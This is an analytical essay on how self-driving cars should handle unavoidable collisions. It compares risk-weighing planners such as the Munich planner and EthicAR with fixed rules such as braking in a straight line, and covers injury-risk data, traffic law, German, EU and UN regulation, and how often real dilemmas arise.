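The penalties add up to 8 if the car is not turning right and 58 if it is. The planner weighs the total against the benefit of seeing the light. If the designers valued a clear view at 20 points, the car would move left when it is not turning right and stay where it is otherwise. The probabilities matter as much as the magnitudes. If the chance of a collision from behind were 0.3% instead of 0.03%, that penalty would rise from 3 to 30, and the car would stay where it is in both cases.

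The four collision risks total 6.5 points, far less than the 50 for a spoiled right turn. On these figures, spoiling one turn is as bad as a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian, which would be hard to defend in public. The magnitudes are only illustrative, but any set of magnitudes implies trade-offs of this kind, even for items that look routine.

### Where the severities come from

A real planner needs measured numbers, and for severity these come mainly from injury-risk curves, which relate the chance of an injury to some feature of the collision, usually the impact speed. Researchers fit these curves to crashes in which they know both the speed and the injuries.

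Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, reproduce figures from a British study of 108 collisions between vehicles and pedestrians:

| Impact speed (km/h) | Slight injury | Severe injury | Fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–20 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 20–30 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 30–40 | 53% | 43% | 4% |
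| 40–50 | 22% | 65% | 13% |
| 50–60 | 0% | 89% | 11% |
| Over 60 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Injuries clearly get worse as speed rises, but the individual figures are imprecise. The share of pedestrians who died is lower at 50–60 km/h than at 40–50 km/h, which is almost certainly due to chance. About 85% of the collisions happened below 50 km/h, leaving only about 16 in the two highest speed bands. The 11% figure matches one death among nine people, which has a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 48%. A planner that treats 11% as exact could be using a figure several times too high or too low. Pedestrians' ages and vehicle size also affect the risk, and car design has changed since researchers collected the older data.

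Speed is not the only thing that matters. The harm estimate that Geisslinger and colleagues use starts from the change in speed. For road user A in a collision with B, this is

$$\Delta v_A = v_{\text{rel}} \times \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

where *m* is mass and *v*<sub>rel</sub> is A's speed relative to B, which depends on both speeds and on the angle between the two directions of travel. They then convert the result into the harm value:

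$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v_A - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> are fitted constants, and *c*<sub>area</sub> depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The curve gives the probability of an injury that doctors would rate as serious or worse.

If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2. If the same car meets a 15-tonne lorry head-on, with both travelling at 50 km/h, the car's speed changes by about 91 km/h and the lorry's by about 9. These figures follow from physics and are fairly secure. The constants in the risk curve are less certain because they come from police reports, which miss many minor collisions, so the curve probably overstates the danger of low-speed impacts.

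Pickering and Burnham tried to predict injuries quickly enough for a car to use the predictions when choosing where to steer. In their scenario, a car cannot stop in time and must hit either a rigid barrier or a group of pedestrians. The software first calculates the impact speed. A car that starts at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared over the last 10 metres hits at 17.3 metres per second, or 62 km/h. The software uses this speed to estimate the pedestrians' injuries. For the people in the car, it estimates how far the front will crumple, using a simple mass-and-spring model of a 2010 Toyota Yaris. The estimate is 0.69 metres, and damage starts to reach the cabin beyond 0.59 metres.

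The software compares the two outcomes by placing each on a five-step severity scale. The steps score 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400, rising steeply because the researchers wanted the car to avoid severe collisions above all. An outcome between two steps gets a weighted mix of their scores. The software then multiplies the score by the number of people. Pickering and Burnham report a score of 476 for hitting two pedestrians and 390 for hitting the barrier with two people in the car, so the car hits the barrier.

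The researchers' figure of 390 for the barrier is wrong by their own formula. The predicted crumpling lies about 71% of the way from the step that scores 36 to the step that scores 576, which gives 417 per person and 834 for two. The formula gives 390 if the two weights are swapped. With the correct figure, the car would steer into the two pedestrians. The comparison also rests on the researchers' own judgement, not on crash data, that a crumple of 0.58 metres is as severe as hitting a pedestrian at 56 km/h.

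### The Munich planner, step by step

Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich wanted a planner that would share risk fairly as well as reduce it. To find the risk on each candidate path, the software first uses a neural network to predict where every other road user will go. Each prediction is a spread of possible positions around the most likely one. From this spread and the sizes of the vehicles, the software calculates the probability of a collision at each moment along the path.

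The method multiplies the chance of a collision at each moment by the estimated harm, and takes the highest value along the path as the risk to that road user. It does not add the values up, because the chances of hitting the same cyclist at two successive moments are not independent. The method then applies a cap on acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the cap and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time it loses.

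The software then scores the remaining paths. The risk part of the score combines four principles:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

*J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk across all road users, so it favours the lowest total. *J*<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users, so it favours equal treatment. *J*<sub>M</sub> reflects the worst harm anyone could suffer on that path, however unlikely, so it protects the worst-off. *J*<sub>R</sub> is a deduction for responsibility. The weights *w* set how much each principle counts.

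A small example shows how the first two interact. Suppose that only the car and a cyclist are involved, that both weights are 1, and that the other two terms are the same on every path:

| Path | Risk to the car's occupants | Risk to the cyclist | Average | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.070 |
| B | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 |
| C | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |

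A planner that minimised total risk would choose A. Adding the equality term makes B the best path, which shifts risk from the cyclist to the car's occupants, as the researchers intended, and slightly raises the total. But C also scores better than A, although it is no safer for the cyclist and five times as risky for the occupants. If B were unavailable, the planner would therefore choose C and put its passengers in more danger without making anyone safer. According to the summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that some of the principles can directly oppose each other.

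The worst-off term leaves out probability, so its values are usually much larger than those of the other terms. The researchers raise it to a power to shrink it, so the choice of power affects the term's influence as much as its weight does.

The responsibility term makes the planner give less weight to the risk to people who helped create the danger. A pedestrian who steps out illegally loses some protection, though never all of it. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility, because their vehicles bring more danger to the road. The researchers hoped this would discourage people from walking in front of self-driving cars just because they know the cars will stop.

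The researchers tested the ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner that counted only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk, looking at the 100 highest risks that each group of road users faced. The ethical planner left the car's occupants with about the same risk as the selfish one and put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk. In the simulated crashes, however, total harm to people outside the car was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, though there were few crashes to compare. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test.

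They also left society to set the final weights and the cap on risk. Anyone who wants to use the planner still has to decide how much a cyclist's safety should count against the passengers', but the software has a definite place to enter the answer.

### What researchers have built since

The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced that it would test the software on the road with its research vehicle, EDGAR. The software's two main successors, from 2025 and 2026, have been tested only in simulation.

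*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* criticises the Munich planner for measuring risk only from the car's point of view. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and then cuts in. Its sensors cover the whole scene, so it calculates a low risk, but the other driver does not know what it is about to do. This is a fair criticism of how the planner handles uncertainty. The paper goes too far when it says the planner also ignores differences in severity, since the Munich formula gives a pedestrian and a car very different harm values for the same collision.

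The researchers simulated 683 scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway. Compared with a planner that minimised only the car's own risk, one that balanced the car's risk with other people's raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. A planner that counted only other people's risk did worst overall, because it put the car's occupants in much more danger without consistently making others much safer. These percentages are changes in the planner's risk estimates, not in crash rates. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because good models of what other drivers expect barely exist yet.

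Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the Munich harm formula and three of its principles, leaving out responsibility, to train a driving system called EthicAR by reinforcement learning. EthicAR earns a reward for making progress and driving smoothly, but it must also keep a separate running total, the ethical cost, below a limit. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the training software replays them more often than ordinary ones.

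EthicAR was trained on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's traffic recordings and tested on 75 new ones. With the strictest limit, the average risk to other people was 0.071, compared with 0.398 for a similar driver trained without an ethical cost. The risk to the car itself also fell, from 0.082 to 0.029. A version trained to protect only itself put others at a risk of 0.099. That is not far from 0.071, given how much the results varied between scenarios, so most of the benefit may come from training the car to be careful at all rather than from the ethical principles.

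### An answer in every situation

Goodall claims that one advantage of risk management is that it always produces a recommendation, even if that is to hold course. If a car follows rules and two of them conflict, it may stop on a fast road unless it has a fallback. It may also do something dangerous to keep a rule. For example, if its rules put avoiding other vehicles first in a given situation, it might speed up for a 1% chance of avoiding a collision, when braking would have led to a mild one.

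The claim is true as long as every harm is measured on one scale. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents a method that scores paths against a list of rules. Designers can leave two rules unranked if they cannot say which matters more, such as the safety of property and the safety of animals. Two paths can then both come out as best, and something else has to decide between them. A planner can always pick a single best path only if someone has already decided how much a dead animal counts against a damaged car.

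The best option also depends on how the planner summarises uncertainty. In another of Wongpiromsarn's examples, a car is travelling at 54 km/h towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The chance that one of them steps out is 0.1% if the car keeps its speed and 1% if it slows gently, because some people take slowing as an invitation to cross. She measures severity by the square of the impact speed in metres per second, which is 225 without braking and 175 after gentle braking. Keeping speed has the lower expected severity, at 0.225 compared with 1.75 for slowing. But a planner that minimises the worst-case severity would slow down, because 175 is less than 225.

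The car could also avoid any collision by stopping, which breaks less important rules about traffic flow and comfort, or by moving a metre sideways, which breaks a less important rule about staying in lane. If the designers tolerate a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car drives on. Otherwise it stops or moves over, depending on how strict they are about the lane. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows that minimising expected harm is one option among several, and crash data cannot determine which to use.

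An answer is also of little use if the car misunderstands the scene. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the official investigation of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The system detected her about six seconds before the impact, but kept changing its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. As a result, its software never produced a reasonable plan to avoid her, and better estimates of the size of each possible harm would not have helped.

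### Auditing a driver that has learned

Goodall's most direct contrast between this approach and machine learning is its advantage in transparency. After a crash, investigators could ask for the car's calculations and trace why it acted as it did. The mistake in Pickering and Burnham's barrier figure supports this claim, since anyone with the formula and a calculator can find it. If a neural network made an equivalent mistake, there would be no line of arithmetic to check.

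The Munich planner is only partly open to inspection. Investigators could read the weights and the risk to each road user, but the collision probabilities depend on a neural network's predictions. They could see that the planner gave a cyclist a 2% chance of swerving, but could not easily find out why the estimate was 2% rather than 10%.

EthicAR relies more on learning. Anyone can inspect its ethical formula, but the software uses the formula only during training. On the road, a trained network sets a target position and speed directly from the car's observations, without calculating anybody's risk. Investigators could later work out how risky the chosen path was, but they couldn't check how the car had weighed it against other paths, because it made no such comparison.

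The formula does not reliably determine what the car learns, either. Li and Okhrin also trained a version without the network's memory of recent events. With the strictest limit, this version put other people at more risk when trained on the ethical cost (0.213) than on the selfish one (0.158). The difference is small compared with the variation between scenarios, but an auditor who read only the formula would have expected the opposite. Investigators have to test a learned driver's behaviour to find out what values it acts on.

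Checking a learned driver's proposals before the car follows them can keep some transparency. Wongpiromsarn's method can rank paths from any planner, learned or not, and show which rule made one path better than another. This would explain why the car accepted a path, but not why the network proposed it or failed to propose a safer one. The check also relies on predictions of what other people will do, so it can be no better than those predictions.

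### Changing the numbers

The remaining advantage Goodall identifies is that engineers can adjust the system. They can update the probabilities as crash records accumulate and the magnitudes when society's preferences change. Adjusting the Munich planner means editing a number, but a learned driver has to be retrained, and the result is harder to predict. When Li and Okhrin tightened the cost limit for the selfish version of EthicAR from 1.0 to 0.75, the car's own average risk, which the limit was supposed to control, rose from 0.025 to 0.044.

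Each change also weakens the evidence that the car is safe. Goodall estimates that a self-driving car must drive 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that it is safer than a human driver. Much of that evidence may still apply after a small update, but somebody has to show that it does. Simulation can help if the simulated road users behave like real ones, but in the Munich tests they did not react to the car at all.

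Adjusting the numbers can also make them harder to audit. Goodall suggests that engineers could set the magnitudes indirectly, by tuning them until the car's driving seems reasonable and predictable. This is sensible engineering, but a magnitude set this way no longer measures how bad an event is. If engineers raised the penalty for a spoiled right turn to 50 because the car kept changing lanes at junctions, an investigator would be wrong to read that number as a moral judgement about pedestrians, even though the car would still use it to weigh the turn against the risk to them.

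## The case for fixing the response in advance by rule

People outside the company that built it can rarely predict what a planner that weighs risks will do in an emergency, because its choice depends on many estimates that change from moment to moment. Some writers would give up that flexibility for a rule short enough for a cyclist, a judge and a programmer to know in advance. The simplest candidate is to brake. Asked about such dilemmas in 2016, Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's X project, said the answer is almost always "slam on the brakes".

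### Braking in a straight line

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, developed that advice into an argument. She imagines a properly maintained car that cannot stop in time to avoid a collision. It can brake in a straight line and hit one obstacle, or swerve while braking and hit another. Neither obstacle is a vehicle. She concludes that the car should always brake in a straight line, whatever the obstacles are, and that human drivers should do the same.

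Davnall's argument starts from the uncertainty of every outcome. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought we should first ask which acts would be wrong if we knew all the relevant facts, and only then ask how to act under risk. On that view, trolley-style dilemmas are a sensible first step. Davnall thinks the two questions are inseparable, and borrows an example from Barbara Fried. Any large stadium project carries a small risk of killing a builder. The city council has to decide whether to build and how much to spend on the builders' safety, not whether sport is worth a life. Similarly, a car chooses between manoeuvres with uncertain outcomes rather than between victims.

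Swerving is riskier than braking in a straight line. If an obstacle is inside the car's stopping distance, the car has room only for a sharp swerve, and tyres that are turning the car hard have less grip left to slow it. A swerving car is therefore likely to hit things at a higher speed, and may skid or spin into them sideways. People nearby also find it harder to predict where it will go and get out of its way. On a bend, the car may steer enough to stay in its lane, and Davnall expects it to have slowed down for the bend already.

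A swerve might still be worth the extra risk if the car had information showing that hitting the other obstacle would do much less harm. Davnall replies that the car cannot have enough information. Its sensors view a group of people from the side, so two visible pedestrians may hide a third. Clothing can hide how frail someone is. Children who have run into the road may run back towards the pavement just as the car swerves that way, and a grass verge may conceal a ditch. Checking whether someone has a criminal record would require access to databases. Since an emergency lasts only seconds, every car would have to constantly collect such data about everyone around it, which would be a huge invasion of privacy. Richer pedestrians would probably also find ways to feed the cars false information.

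This is convincing about criminal records, but less so about telling a child from a hedge, which a driving system can often do. To show that even an easy case favours braking, Davnall describes an empty car on a straight road with flat verges, and a single pedestrian who steps out. She argues that before swerving, the system would need to establish with certainty that the car could steer sharply enough, that its tyres would hold and that there was no hidden danger on the verge. But if the car brakes, it will certainly hit the pedestrian, and the severity of the injuries is uncertain. A fair comparison requires the probability of harm from each manoeuvre, not certainty about either. Her premises support Chatham's "almost always" better than they support "always".

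### Trucks and tailgaters

Davnall claims a full solution only for events with a single vehicle. She also considers a harder case from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, in which a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for a car with five passengers. The car could escape by mounting the pavement, where an elderly pedestrian is walking. Braking does little to soften a collision with a truck that keeps coming, and she calls the question of whether to swerve "absurdly complex". If the truck is still far away and the kerb is low, mounting the kerb and then stopping may be safer for the people in the car. On a narrow, crowded street, the car may have nowhere to go. She still sees little to lose from braking hard in any version, because it lets the car turn more sharply and gives the truck driver more room to correct.

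Hard braking directly raises the risk of a collision from behind. In another of Davnall's examples, a tarpaulin blows off a vehicle in the next lane while a large truck is following too closely. The car should brake gently enough for the truck not to hit it, even if that means running into the tarpaulin. But designers who allow this have to decide which objects the car may hit, and trust it to recognise them. Davnall leans towards braking hard anyway, partly because the law generally blames the driver behind, but she claims only that this policy is good enough to be worth considering.

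In the case of the deer on the country road, her argument applies to the choice between the deer and the ditch, but not to the oncoming car, because that is a second vehicle. She gives a separate reason not to steer towards oncoming traffic, which is that the speeds of the two vehicles add together.

### Traffic law as the rule

Legislators and courts have spent decades working out what drivers owe each other. A group from Ford and Stanford University, including the engineer Chris Gerdes, thinks this work already contains the answers a self-driving car needs. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, the group's project began partly with the question of whether Ford's policy of always following the law applied to automated driving.

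*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) treats driving as a social contract. Under this contract, a car owes each road user a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm them, but has no obligation to produce the best outcome for society. It may not breach its duty to one person to rescue another. Within that limit, avoiding a collision takes priority over obeying the traffic code.

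This priority comes from the defence of necessity, which excuses people who break a law to prevent a greater harm. In Florida, for example, the defendant must have faced a real and imminent threat of significant harm to a person, with no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done. In 2016 a Texas court also held that drivers commit no offence if they prudently leave their lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed into it. A California court had gone further in 1959, holding that ordinary care includes swerving when that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. These rulings are hard to reconcile with Davnall's claim that road law in many major jurisdictions supports a policy of not swerving.

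D'Amato and colleagues let a car break the traffic code, for instance by leaving its lane, only when a collision is imminent and the car has no lawful way to avoid it. The car must also predict that obeying the code would do more harm, and the manoeuvre must not breach its duty of care to another road user. Finally, the car must predict that by the end of the manoeuvre it will be obeying the code again or will have reached a safe state.

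Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, which drivers may not cross. If the other lane is empty, the car may cross the line to go around the pedestrian. If another car is coming, the self-driving car must stay in its lane and brake fully, even though it will hit the pedestrian. The pedestrian is already part of the emergency, and the software may not endanger the people in the other car, who are not.

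To apply this rule, the software needs a minimum distance to keep from other road users. D'Amato and colleagues define a "duty of care envelope" around the car, which is the smallest distance that still counts as reasonable care. It varies with factors such as speed, road surface and the type of road user. Suppose two cars are approaching each other, each at 90 km/h, so the gap between them shrinks by 50 metres every second. One needs three seconds in the other's lane to get round a deer. If they start 220 metres apart, they will be 70 metres apart, or 1.4 seconds from meeting, when that car returns to its own lane. The manoeuvre is allowed if the designer has set the minimum at one second, but not at two. Someone still has to decide how much risk to the oncoming driver is reasonable, and the rule expresses that decision as a distance.

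D'Amato and colleagues avoid the need for a severity scale by counting every collision as a harm, however serious it is. This has some odd results. Animals are among the hazards a car may try to avoid, so it could apparently cross a double yellow line for a squirrel as readily as for a moose, although the defence of necessity requires a threat to a person. The car also must not deliberately cause one collision to escape another. Taken literally, this stops it from scraping an empty parked car to avoid hitting a child. The group wants to avoid drawing new people into a crash, but that reason does not apply to an empty car. They accept that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome.

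### Protecting people who are out of the way

Lawlor gives a moral reason for protecting people who are not yet part of the emergency. In Lawlor's example, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One judges the gap correctly and reaches the far lane, which has no traffic. Five follow too late for an approaching car to stop before hitting them. The seventh stays on the pavement. A car programmed only to minimise deaths would swerve and hit either the person in the far lane or the one on the pavement, with no basis for choosing between them.

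Most people would think it worse to hit the person on the pavement. Lawlor explains this by treating pavements, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands as safe spaces, which cars should stay out of even when driving into them would save more lives. The first runner deserves protection too, because she is somewhere she is allowed to be. If cars swerved to save the larger group, the five who misjudged the gap would effectively get her killed.

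This rule doesn't depend on who is to blame. In another of Lawlor's cases, a freak wind blows two pedestrians into the road while a third stays on the pavement. The two did nothing wrong, but the car still should not swerve into the third. A car could hardly distinguish someone who stepped out from someone blown into the road. This is a practical problem for any planner that, like the Munich one, gives less protection to people who helped create the danger. Unlike Davnall, Lawlor thinks a car should swerve if it can do so without putting anyone else at risk.

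### When obeying the traffic code causes trouble

Strict obedience can also cause problems when no crash is imminent. In Suryana and colleagues' interviews about a self-driving car stuck behind a cyclist at a double yellow line, only one of the 18 specialists explicitly thought the car should stay there, and he or she was also the only one with a background in the legal side of self-driving cars. Several others thought it should overtake, arguing that a car close behind makes a cyclist uncomfortable and that holding up traffic frustrates other people and can create new risks. The other 17 can't all be counted in favor of overtaking, because the interviewers mainly asked what the car would do, and not everyone said what it should do.

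Under the Ford and Stanford principles, the car would have to stay behind the cyclist unless the law allowed it to pass. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that strict compliance can slow traffic. They want developers who think a rule is bad to raise it with regulators, so that companies do not choose which laws to follow. They allow some interpretation where the law is vague. For instance, if the law lets cars cross into the opposite lane to avoid an obstruction, the software may count a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction.

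*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that lets a car depart from a traffic rule by degrees. The software continually scores how well the car's behaviour would satisfy a policymaker, the cyclist and the driver, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If a score falls below a set threshold, the car plans a new path. The policymaker's score is 1 while the car keeps to its own side of the road, and falls exponentially as the car moves further over the centre line. With the researchers' settings, a car one metre over the line scores about 0.82. Their simulations suggest that this could help a car get out of situations like the one with the cyclist. But it makes the traffic rule another quantity to trade off, and someone has to choose the thresholds and how quickly each score falls.

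### What governments require

Official rules tend to limit the reasons a car may use to choose a victim, and leave the choice of manoeuvre largely to manufacturers. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 unusually explicit rules for automated driving. When harm is unavoidable, the rules require designers to program cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Cars may not distinguish between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition, and may not offset one victim against another. The commission thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but that people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

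The commission declined to write a rule for true dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. It concluded that these depend too much on the situation for anyone to standardise them or to program a response beyond ethical question.

The rule on animals is clear when a car must hit either a deer or a person. It is less helpful when swerving around the deer carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of bruising a passenger, because the commission did not specify how small a risk to people the car could accept to spare an animal. The commission also did not rank animals against property. The rule conflicts with a literal reading of the Ford and Stanford principles, since a car that followed it would scrape the empty parked car to miss the child.

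Germany put part of this into law in 2021. Section 1e of its Road Traffic Act requires driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm to one of several legally protected interests is unavoidable, the system must take into account how important each is and give human life the highest priority. If danger to human life is unavoidable, it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The section does not mention animals. Because it prioritizes human life, whereas the commission's rule covered any injury to a person, it is less explicit about a minor injury to a person weighed against an animal's death.

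The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) originally covered fully automated vehicles that operate in a set area, travel a fixed route or park themselves. It defines unreasonable risk as risk higher than that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable conditions. It defines emergency operation as a response to events that need prompt action to limit harm to human health or damage to property, and does not mention animals. The 2022 technical annex includes the same ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. It also forbids cars to put the lives of people inside above those of people outside, which would rule out a purely egoistic planner. The current version of the regulation dates from March 2026.

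Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act does not rank people, animals and property, or specify when a car should brake or swerve. UN guidelines from 2023 use a similar model of a "competent and careful" driver. Suryana and colleagues point out that the guidelines apply this model to situations such as another car cutting in, where avoiding a crash benefits everyone. It is much less clear what a careful and competent driver would do when protecting one person endangers another.

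The UN now has binding rules too, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted them on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). There are two parallel regulations, UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation, so that countries with different vehicle certification systems can use them.

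*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, quotes the draft technical regulation before its adoption. Under the draft, the system's driving must not cause a collision, and when a collision is unavoidable the system must "aim to mitigate its severity". This is closer to minimising expected harm than to a fixed manoeuvre, but the draft set no numerical performance requirements. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), regulators will rely mainly on manufacturers' safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring on the road, and less on pass-or-fail tests. Gardner, in *UN automated driving regulation* (2026), also describes the approach as performance-based and expects it to help bring self-driving vehicles to Britain.

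Late in the UN negotiations, in May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures, a group concerned with animals and AI, proposed including animals in the definition of "other road users". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the other experts noted that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. But some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the question to a meeting in July, after the vote on the regulations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group expects at least two more rounds of amendments. In September, experts were still revising the guidance on how to interpret the rules.

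### Harm that the car could foresee

A fixed rule will sometimes make a car do harm that it could have foreseen and avoided. The three proposals differ in how often this would happen. In each of these cases, a child is in the road and the car cannot stop in time:

| Situation | Davnall | D'Amato and colleagues | Lawlor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other lane is clear | Brake in a straight line | Cross into the other lane | Cross into the other lane |
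| An oncoming car is close | Brake in a straight line | Brake in lane | Brake in lane |
| There is a low hedge beside the road, and nobody near it | Brake in a straight line | Brake in lane | Swerve, if this endangers nobody else |

In the last case, two of the three rules make the car hit the child even if its sensors clearly show a soft hedge with nobody nearby. The child's parents could reasonably ask why the car didn't use that information.

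Davnall replies that designers set a policy for every car of the same model, including those that misjudge the hedge, so they cannot judge it by how one crash turned out. Suppose that, across a fleet, software concludes 1,000 times that a swerve would save a pedestrian, and that braking in a straight line would seriously injure someone in 300 of those cases. If swerving would seriously injure someone in 100, a fixed rule of braking in a straight line causes 200 more serious injuries than swerving. If the software often misjudges the situation and swerving would seriously injure someone in 400, the rule prevents 100. The argument from fleet-wide consistency therefore depends on how often swerves go wrong, so people who prefer a fixed rule need crash data as much as people who prefer to minimise risk.

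Predictability is a separate benefit because it lets other people plan around the car. Pedestrians on the pavement do not need to worry that a car will swerve towards them to save someone else, and other drivers do not have to learn new habits. Counting injuries in those 1,000 emergencies would miss some of this benefit, since predictability also affects how people behave the rest of the time. Davnall does not estimate the size of the benefit. Predictability is also a reason to choose a rule that people can easily understand, but the rule need not forbid all swerving. Lawlor's rule, for example, protects people on the pavement and still lets the car hit the hedge.

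A drawback of consistency is that if a rule is wrong for a certain kind of emergency, every car that follows it will make the same mistake until someone changes the rule.

Krügel and Uhl raise a different objection, that "hitting the brakes" cannot settle how cars distribute risk in ordinary traffic. A car that always brakes in a straight line still has to choose how fast to pass a row of parked cars. If a child steps out from between them, that speed affects whether the car can stop and how hard it hits the child if it can't.

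## Whether forced choices happen, and what they look like

Many engineers think self-driving cars will hardly ever face such dilemmas. Andrew Chatham, a Google engineer, said in 2016 that "we have yet to encounter one of these problems", although the company's cars had by then driven millions of miles. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* quotes his argument that a car forced to choose between a pram and a grandmother has usually made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier, so programmers who want to save lives should work on preventing that mistake. If a dilemma did arise, Chatham would have the car brake, because it knows most about what is directly in front of it and can brake more precisely than it can swerve.

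*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) summarises and answers a more general argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A trolley case requires both an unavoidable collision and enough control for the car to decide who gets hurt, and Himmelreich doubts that the two occur together. A slow car has time to choose, but it can usually stop, and driving into a wall would probably injure its passengers rather than kill them. A car going fast enough for the wall to kill them probably has too little time and grip left to choose what it hits.

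This is a good argument against dilemmas in which somebody is certain to die either way, but it is weaker against forced-choice events in general. The braking car takes about a second and a half to reach the deer on the country road, and it still has a choice because its brakes and steering work throughout.

### Rare events and long distances

Keeling thinks that real dilemmas are plausible, but argues that trolley cases would matter even if none happened. No real gas is an ideal gas, yet the ideal gas law describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real gases. Imaginary moral cases can inform real decisions in the same way. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a self-driving car brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the crowd and kill several people. If the car accelerates into him, it will kill him but save them. If avoiding harm were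 all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling presumes that braking is permissible, so the difference between doing harm and allowing it seems to matter too.

That is a sound defence of thought experiments, but a company also needs to know how often dilemmas happen before it decides whether its engineers should work on them or on detecting pedestrians sooner.

Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* argues that even very rare events add up. By one estimate, people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. An event that happens once in 12 billion miles would then happen about 1,000 times a year, and one that happens once in a billion miles would happen about 12,000 times.

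Chatham's experience doesn't rule out rates far higher than these. If a fleet drives 2 million miles without a dilemma, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per million miles, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over 12 trillion miles a year, that would be 18 million dilemmas. But the lower rates are only illustrations, so they aren't evidence that thousands of dilemmas actually happen.

People disagree partly about what counts as a forced choice. The writer at Freewheeling remembers a rabbit running out in front of the car on an icy country road. His father hit it rather than brake suddenly and risk a skid that might have killed them both. That was a forced choice, though nothing like choosing between a pram and a grandmother, and many drivers will have faced something similar.

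Freewheeling also suggests that companies have a commercial reason to dismiss the subject. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive said that its cars would put their passengers' lives first, and the company retracted the statement a week later after a public backlash. The engineers may still be right, but this motive is a reason to check their claim against crash records.

### What the crash reports contain

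Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report any collision that causes property damage, injury or death. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, used ChatGPT to extract data from 970 of these reports, dated from October 2014 to March 2026, and sorted the collisions into types:

| Type of collision | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle ran into the back of the stopped self-driving car | 266 | 27.4% |
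| Other or ambiguous | 212 | 21.9% |
| Conflict with traffic from the side at a junction | 180 | 18.6% |
| Changing lanes or merging | 156 | 16.1% |
| Conflict at the kerb or with a parked vehicle | 116 | 12.0% |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 17 | 1.8% |
| Turning across another vehicle's path | 14 | 1.4% |
| Low-speed stop or obstruction | 9 | 0.9% |

Most of these collisions do not resemble dilemmas. A car that is hit while waiting at a red light, for example, has no choice to make. The other party was a vehicle in 901 cases, a pedestrian in three and an animal in one.

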